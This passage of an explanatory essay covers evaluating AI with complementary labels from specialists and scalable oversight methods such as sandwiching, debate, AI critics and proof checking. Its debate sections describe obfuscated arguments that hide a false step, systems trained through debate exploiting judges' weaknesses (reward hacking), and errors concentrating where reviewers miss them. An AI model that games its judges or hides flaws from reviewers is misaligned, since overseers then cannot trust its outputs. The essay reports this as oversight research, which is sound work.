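With 1,000 patients and four options, about 250 patients get a yes and 750 get a no. If the system avoided the rejected option for 700 of the 750, q is 0.933 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. The raw figure of 93% overstates the system's accuracy, because even a system that was always wrong would avoid the rejected option two-thirds of the time.

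The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. But it applies to the whole set of answers and is little help in judging any one of them. If the system avoids the rejected option for a particular patient, the chance that its answer is right rises only from 80% to 86% (0.80 / 0.933).

### How many rejections replace an ordinary label

A rejection carries less information than an ordinary label. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels and (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for complementary ones. To be equally precise, a developer therefore needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels:

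| | True accuracy 20% | True accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 11 times | 3.5 times |
| 16 options | 71 times | 18.5 times |

The number of labels needed rises with the number of options because most rejections then concern options that the system would not have picked anyway. With 16 options, a system that is right 20% of the time avoids the rejected option in 94.7% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time does so in 98.7%. Measuring such a small difference takes many labels.

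Training on complementary labels becomes harder for the same reason. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* that existing methods are competitive mainly on tasks with about ten classes. They raised accuracy on a 100-class image test from 6% to 46% by giving the labeller, an AI model, the same four candidate labels for every image in a group of similar ones. The accuracy formula above would not work with such labels, because it holds only if every wrong option is equally likely to be rejected. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) describe training methods that make weaker assumptions about how complementary labels arise in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*.

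The protocol also produces some ordinary labels, since about one question in K gets a yes. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine both kinds of label. One averages the two accuracy estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The other finds the accuracy that would make the observed results most likely. The two methods gave nearly the same results in their experiments.

For the chest pain patients, the 250 ordinary labels and 750 rejections are as informative as about 464 ordinary labels (250 + 750/3.5). With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, 1,000 questions are only as informative as about 76 ordinary labels, and 63 of those come from the yes answers.

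### Asking about the answer the system gave

A developer who wants to measure only one system can choose the specialist based on the system's answer instead of at random. If the system says that the cause is in the lungs, the developer can ask the lung specialist, whose yes or no shows whether the system is right. This makes 1,000 questions as informative as 1,000 ordinary labels, instead of 464. It requires nothing more of the specialists, since the original protocol already assumes that they can recognise the cases in their own field.

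Random questions make more sense when the developer wants to test many systems on the same items, because the developer can use the same rejections to score any system, including future ones. With questions chosen to fit one system's answers, the developer would have to ask the expert again whenever another system answered differently.

### Tests with perfect specialists

Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists. Their experiments therefore show how the estimates behave if specialists never make a mistake, but not whether real specialists can supply such labels.

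The first tests used four standard benchmarks and two small OpenAI models. The table shows the average estimate from three runs, with its typical chance error in brackets. The developer has 300 ordinary labels, or 120 for GPQA. The last column shows the weighted average after adding K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy on full answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Both kinds combined |
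|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA-USMLE | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
| MATH-MC | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |
| MATH-MC, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9% (2.1) | 80.4% (5.0) | 83.9% (1.6) |

The estimates behave as the formulas predict. On MMLU-Pro, adding 2,700 rejections reduced the chance error from 2.4 to 1.8 points. About 240 more ordinary labels would have done the same, so rejections are worth collecting only if each one costs much less than an ordinary label.

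These benchmarks also don't divide their options among specialties. All the options in a mathematics question may be numbers, and someone who can rule out one of them can probably work out the right answer. Two other datasets come closer to the intended use. In EDINET-Bench, a system reads a Japanese company's financial report and says which of 16 industries the company belongs to, so an analyst who covers one industry could say that the company isn't in it. In Medical Abstracts, a system assigns a medical paper's abstract to a category of disease.

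The finance test shows how little rejections can add. The original dataset has 496 reports, which would yield about 31 yes answers and 465 rejections. The ordinary labels alone gave an estimated accuracy of 19.4%, with a chance error of 7.1 points, and the rejections alone gave 10.8%, with a chance error of 16.5 points. Combining them reduced the error only to 6.5 points. At an accuracy of 20%, 465 rejections are worth fewer than seven ordinary labels under the cost formula.

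The combined estimate from 3,269 reports was 22.6%, with an error of 2.6 points. Adding rejections helped more on the medical abstracts, where there were fewer options and the system was more accurate. It reduced the error there from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

### Designing agents with rejections

Yin and colleagues also tested whether rejections can help improve a system. They used ADAS and AFlow, programs that search for good workflows, the sequences of prompts and steps that a language model follows. These programs normally score each candidate workflow against an answer key, but here they used complementary labels. The workflows they found did better than hand-designed ones on GPQA, MATH-MC and Medical Abstracts. On Medical Abstracts, the best ADAS workflow listed the medical principles in an abstract, then used the list to choose a disease category.

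This is encouraging, but the comparison with hand-designed workflows doesn't show how much the search lost by working without an answer key. The scores were also noisy. GPQA had only 88 questions for choosing among workflows, so with one rejection per question, the estimated accuracy of a workflow that is right 47% of the time would have a chance error of about 12 points.

Yin and colleagues ran each search with two scores, the raw q and the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever did better. On the medical abstracts, ADAS reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the calculated accuracy. On GPQA, it reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the calculated accuracy. They attribute the difference to the formula, which magnifies noise. But calculated accuracy always rises with q, so both scores rank workflows in the same order. The differences may instead come from chance, or from how the search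 programs respond to the size of a score.

### When specialists wrongly say no

The accuracy formula assumes that specialists never reject the right answer. Suppose instead that each specialist wrongly says no to 10% of the cases in their own field, regardless of what the AI system answered. This error rate is invented, and the calculation is not from Yin and colleagues' paper. For 1,000 chest pain patients and a system that is right 80% of the time:

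1. The developer happens to send 250 patients to the specialist whose field contains the cause. These specialists wrongly say no to 25 of them.
2. The other 750 patients go to specialists who correctly say no, which makes 775 rejections in total.
3. The system avoids the rejected option in 700 of the 750 correct rejections, as before.
4. In the 25 wrong rejections, the rejected option is the right answer. The system avoids it only when the system is wrong, which happens 5 times.
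5. So q is 705/775, or 0.910, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.910 − 2, or about 73%.

Wrong answers about 25 patients in 1,000 have lowered the estimate by seven points. The drop is larger for better systems. A perfect system would appear to be 90% accurate, while the estimate for one that guesses blindly would still be correct, at 25%.

The yes answers provide a partial check. If specialists never wrongly say yes, the system will be right for 80% of the patients who get a yes, so the two kinds of label will give different estimates. But with 1,000 patients, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap.

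The result also depends on which cases the specialists get wrong. The estimate would be about 81% if the system had also misdiagnosed every patient involved in the 25 wrong rejections, and 71% if it had diagnosed them all correctly.

People do reject right answers, even on easy items. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to pick a wrong label for ordinary photographs from four candidates. Across four sets of images, the workers mistakenly picked the true label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time. Someone choosing at random among ten classes would make this mistake only 10% of the time, so the workers' low error rates are less impressive than they seem. The workers also picked some wrong labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile", more often than others.

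On one ten-class set, the best method reached 64% accuracy with computer-generated complementary labels but only 38% with the crowdworkers' labels. Wang and colleagues traced most of the gap to workers mistakenly rejecting the correct answer. Using only complementary labels to choose the training settings lowered accuracy by up to nearly five more percentage points, which suggests that agent searches could have the same problem.

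Medical specialists know much more about the cases they judge than crowdworkers do, but they also say no too often. Sekhri, Feder and colleagues (2006), in *How effective are rapid access chest pain clinics?*, followed 8,762 patients from clinics at six English hospitals. The clinics diagnosed 6,396 of them with non-cardiac chest pain. Over three years, about 2.7% of this group died of coronary disease or had an acute coronary problem such as a heart attack, compared with 16.5% of the patients diagnosed with angina. A verdict of "not cardiac" was therefore usually safe, but 194 (32%) of the 599 patients who had one of these events had received it.

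The 32% is closer to the error rate in the calculation above, which is the share of a specialist's own cases that the specialist rejects. If all four specialists wrongly rejected 32% of their own cases, a true accuracy of 80% would be estimated as about 59%. The clinics' real error rate could be very different, because the 599 patients are only those who had an event, and some of them may have developed heart disease after the visit. But a stricter definition of an event gives a similar share. In *Are Rapid Access Chest Pain Clinics effective and fair?*, Timmis, Sekhri and colleagues (2005) counted only coronary deaths and non-fatal heart attacks, and found that the clinics had ruled out a cardiac cause in 72 of 203 patients (35%).

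The patients the clinics missed were younger, had less typical symptoms and more often had a normal heart tracing. An AI system would probably find the same patients difficult, so it would tend to make the same mistakes as the specialists, and the estimate could hide the problem.

### Overlapping fields and answers in no one's field

The protocol assumes that exactly one specialist would say yes to each item. But a cardiologist and an obstetrician could both say yes to a case of heart failure caused by pregnancy. Such overlaps can distort the estimate badly, because when an AI system makes a mistake, it is likely to choose a neighbouring field.

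In an extreme case with four options, the system is right 80% of the time and always chooses the same neighbouring field when it is wrong. If the neighbouring specialist also says yes to every case, only the other two specialists say no, and the system never picks their options. q is therefore 1 and the estimated accuracy is 100%. An estimate from the yes answers would be 50%, because half of them come from the neighbouring specialist, with whom the system agrees only 20% of the time.

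Yin and colleagues recognise that experts' fields can overlap and that their answers can be biased or uncertain. They suggest adapting existing methods for biased, noisy or multiple complementary labels. Methods for biased labels often require the rate at which each option is rejected for each right answer. Researchers usually estimate this from a few items with known answers, but such items may be hard to get for the questions this proposal is meant for.

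Other items belong to none of the specialists. If none of the four options is right, every specialist should say no. The formula then gives the system 25% accuracy on those items, the rate expected from blind guessing, even though all its answers must be wrong.

A specialist who can't tell might also say no, which isn't the same as ruling an answer out. *Prognosis of undiagnosed chest pain*, a study of health records, found 292 cardiovascular events per 10,000 person-years among patients whose pain had no recorded cause, compared with 107 among those whose doctors recorded non-coronary pain. Specialists therefore need the "cannot judge" option here too. Removing the undecided cases could still bias the estimate if those cases are also harder for the AI system.

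A developer can check for both problems by sending a random sample of items to all the specialists. If two say yes to the same item, their fields overlap. If none does, either the answer lies outside all their fields or a specialist has wrongly rejected it. Checking 100 items with four specialists takes 400 questions, and each item that gets exactly one yes also gets an ordinary label.

### Outputs without a list of options

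Many AI outputs, including treatment plans, are not choices from a list. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may make no sense for open-ended problems, but they think some of these problems can be turned into multiple-choice questions. In their slides, they give the example of debugging, where the engineers responsible for each part of a product can say that a fault did not come from their part.

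That works if the fault lies in one part. If the fault is in the interface between two parts, every engineer might honestly say no. Engineers may also have an incentive to say no, because saying yes could bring them blame and extra work.

The method does not suit the pregnant patient's treatment plan as a whole. A cardiologist may have good reason to object to more doxorubicin, but the plan is not one of K options, so the developer can't use the formula to calculate accuracy from the number of such objections. If 30 of 100 plans draw at least one justified objection, at most 70 are good, but those 70 may contain unnoticed errors.

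The developer could instead ask about one decision in the plan, such as whether to give chemotherapy now, in the second trimester or after the birth. But each option affects the lymphoma, the heart and the fetus, so none falls within a single specialist's field.

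## Whether help lets non-specialists judge specialist work

Ruling answers out still requires a specialist for every option. A developer with too few specialists might instead give a non-specialist help, such as an AI critic that looks for errors in the pregnant patient's treatment plan, or two AI systems that debate whether the plan is safe. Good help would let one evaluator judge a wider range of items. But it might only shift the specialist's work, for instance from judging plans to testing the critic.

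### The novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five sources of evidence. The last column applies them to a disagreement between two AI systems.

| Evidence | With human experts | With two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One rebuts every point and the other can't reply | Available, but training may have made both persuasive |
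| Agreement from other experts | Useful if the others thought it through for themselves | Weak if the other systems had similar training |
| Appraisals by people who know the field | Degrees and licences | Test results, which depend on specialists' answer keys |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | No help if both are copies of one model |
| Track record | Past claims that turned out true | Useful if people can check past answers and the model hasn't changed |

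A novice has trouble using experts' arguments because many of their statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice who answers objections. Goldman adds that a quick, smooth reply may suggest mastery, but warns that skilled debaters can fake it. Language models nearly always reply quickly and smoothly, so this sign is little help in choosing between them.

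Agreement helps less than it seems to. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For example, suppose a novice is 50% confident in a claim, and experts X and Y each endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement raises the novice's confidence to 80%. An independent endorsement from Y raises it to 94%, but if Y repeats whatever X believes, it stays at 80%. AI systems can be close to the case where Y repeats X. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

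A track record is probably the best evidence left to a non-specialist. Goldman's example is the prediction of an eclipse, which only an astronomer can make but anyone can confirm on the day. A novice who has seen many such predictions come true has reason to trust the next one. However, an AI system that does well on questions people can check may not do as well on questions they can't.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that Goldman and his successors try to assess the experts because they think a novice has little hope of assessing the issue. Most methods of scalable oversight are attempts to make the issue itself easier to assess.

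### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether such methods work. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists, so the model is "sandwiched" between them. The non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists. Specialists check the result only after the non-specialists are satisfied with it. If a method keeps passing this check, people might trust it on tasks that no specialist can check.

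Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which people could chat with an unreliable model before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
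|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but each task had only four participants after the researchers excluded one from each group who did far better unaided than the rest. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, and the study used answer keys in place of specialists. On the story questions, people lacked time rather than training. They could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it, which is much easier than checking a claim about a drug's effect on the heart.

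The exam questions are closer to specialist work, but people could have done well on them without judging the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Another explanation is that harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but a rough calculation supports their suggestion. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores about 57%, like the unaided participants. If they instead copied the model's answers on the rest, and it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed.

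This strategy stops working on specialist subjects, where a developer needs it most. An evaluator who knows none of the answers would copy the model every time and never catch a mistake.

### Debates about a hidden text

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time.

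In two early experiments, debate helped people judge answers to questions about a text they could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, who could show the judge short quotations from a story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

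These judges lacked access to a text rather than specialist training. Any fluent reader can understand a quotation from a story, so the debaters could supply much of what the judges lacked by choosing the right passage. But a sentence from a cardiology guideline may mean little to someone who can't tell whether it applies to a particular patient. Debate also has a weaker record when no text is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer directly.

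### Research that confirms the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested help on subjects in which people did lack training: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. This is closer to real use than a test in which the adviser is wrong half the time, and it makes deferring to the model much more tempting.

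The longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the first study in full. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. People were right on 55% before the chat and 71% after it, so they would have done better to accept the model's first answer every time. Those who had read both arguments were right on 73% after the chat, and the others on 69%. The group that read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, which is when oversight matters, but their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

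The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

This help made no significant difference. People who received the research questions were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Altogether, the participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

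Doing research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many took a failure to find contradictory evidence as support, and one concluded that the AI must be right because nothing specifically disputed it. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the items that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-specialist to the right answer. The non-specialists therefore struggled partly because they didn't know what to look up.

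The studies covered only simple forms of help and two-option questions, and the participants were laypeople. A cardiologist who researches an obstetric question for 20 minutes would presumably do better than a freelancer, but the studies didn't test experts from related fields.

### Evidence or verdicts

The information a helper shows people seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them and individual workers on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of workers.

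Jain and colleagues then tried different kinds of help on those 280 sentences. Showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. Showing them two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, didn't help either. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI's confident verdicts were accepted and workers with evidence voted on the rest.

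The benefit did not last into a later round, in which more practised workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences without help. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help still improves workers' judgments.

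These workers could judge a wider range of sentences when they had evidence, because they could read the quotations. Quoted evidence could also let a general physician check whether lisinopril is safe in pregnancy. It would help less with a heart scan, which the physician might not be able to interpret even with the right images on the screen.

### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technical subjects without hiding a text from the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. People without expertise in the subjects made 507 decisions. About half of these people began with a false belief about the general topic.

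Judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a significant improvement. Consultancy did not significantly improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 judges, so the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the result does not show that the judges ended up more accurate than chance.

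Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped them and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve on this.

Judges were also right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of judges, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could save specialists' time by sending them only the less confident verdicts and accepting the others. However, about a quarter of the accepted verdicts would be wrong, which is far too many for treatment plans.

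Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is risky. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap in ability between the judge and the supervised system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

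### A flaw that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a long argument can contain a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose an AI system defends a false claim with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent knows the claim is false, so some step must be wrong, but can't work out which. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will almost certainly find that step sound and may side with the system defending the false claim. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Better judges don't solve the problem, because nobody can tell them which step to check.

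Theorists responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which changes the rules so that both systems do a feasible amount of computation and the judge does much less. The method suits claims that follow from a procedure someone can write down, because the honest system can rerun the procedure and point to the step where its opponent's result differs. Many specialist judgements don't follow from such a procedure.

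In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then disputes one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until a person can judge the remaining claim.

The estimator can cast doubt on the whole argument without finding the flaw. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole argument gets 0.999^1000, or about 37%. But an honest prover with an equally fragile argument would do no better. The guarantee therefore assumes that the honest side can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities. Nobody knows how many medical or scientific questions have such an argument.

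Bowkis and colleagues add that the smaller claims may still need expert judgement, and that existing methods cannot properly combine claims whose uncertainties are related. Multiplying the probabilities of 1,000 steps gives the wrong answer if half of them rest on the same doubtful assumption.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that systems trained through debate will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restricts them. Limiting arguments to 150 words or fewer prevented this in its experiments, but such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The false step in First Proof's problem about the random curve might well take more than 150 words to explain to a mathematician from another field.

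Whether debate lets a judge assess work outside their field thus depends on the question the dispute comes down to. If two systems argue over the treatment plan and the remaining question is whether the doxorubicin doses exceed the published limit, a general physician can settle it. If the question is whether delaying chemotherapy harms the patient more than it protects the fetus, the developer still needs specialists, but they only have to answer that question, not read the whole plan.

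### Testing critics on flaws that specialists have marked

A developer who gives evaluators an AI critic needs to know whether its criticisms are right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check this. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with specialists' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The errors include both natural mistakes by AI models and deliberate ones.

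The tests separately measure whether a critic notices that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some other leading models at spotting flawed solutions but worse at identifying what was wrong with them. If a critic notices that a plan is flawed but misidentifies the error, a non-specialist might reject a sound part of the plan.

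| Share of errors correctly identified | Best AI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Reviews of code that reach the wrong verdict | 77% | 60% |
| Reviews of code that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

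The models, all from 2025 or earlier, did at least as well as the experts on most of these tests. But an expert could lose marks for describing a genuine error differently from the specialist who wrote the notes, and another AI model determined whether two descriptions matched. The last row is the most worrying, because people have little reason to question an argument whose conclusion is correct.

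With these datasets, specialists prepare tests instead of judging outputs. This can save a lot of work, since a developer can reuse one set of annotated flaws to test every new critic. But specialists can annotate only the flaws they know about. If training concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, a critic's score on known flaws will overstate how well it finds those errors.

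### Proofs that a program checks

A proof checker such as Lean checks the steps itself instead of giving a person reasons to weigh. It rejects any proof with a false step, so an obfuscated argument can't succeed, however long or fluent it is.

Anthropic has released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely autonomously. As with OpenAI's papers, someone must still compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. This proof is close to an ideal case because the theorem is easy to state: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who knows basic algebra and some Lean can compare that statement with the code, although very few people could follow the proof.

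Small changes to a statement can make a valid proof useless. If the code required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no whole number meets both conditions and there would be no cases to prove. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. With its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error, so a theorem that contains a subtraction may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook.

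For most research mathematics, checking the statement takes a specialist. The problem about the random curve would need formal definitions of the equation, the noise, the upward push at zero and an invariant measure. A mistake in any of them could change the theorem, and a probabilist would be much more likely than an algebraist to notice it. The checker still saves the specialist most of the work, because reading a page of definitions is quicker than refereeing a long proof. It also lets one specialist cover more results, but only in fields whose definitions they know.

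Outside mathematics and software, few outputs can be written as formal statements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that the evidence for AI models that grade reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers. In the treatment plan, a program could confirm that the doxorubicin doses stay under the limit and that no chemotherapy cycle falls within three weeks of the planned birth. But specialists would have to write those rules first, and no rule could confirm that the plan as a whole is right for the patient.
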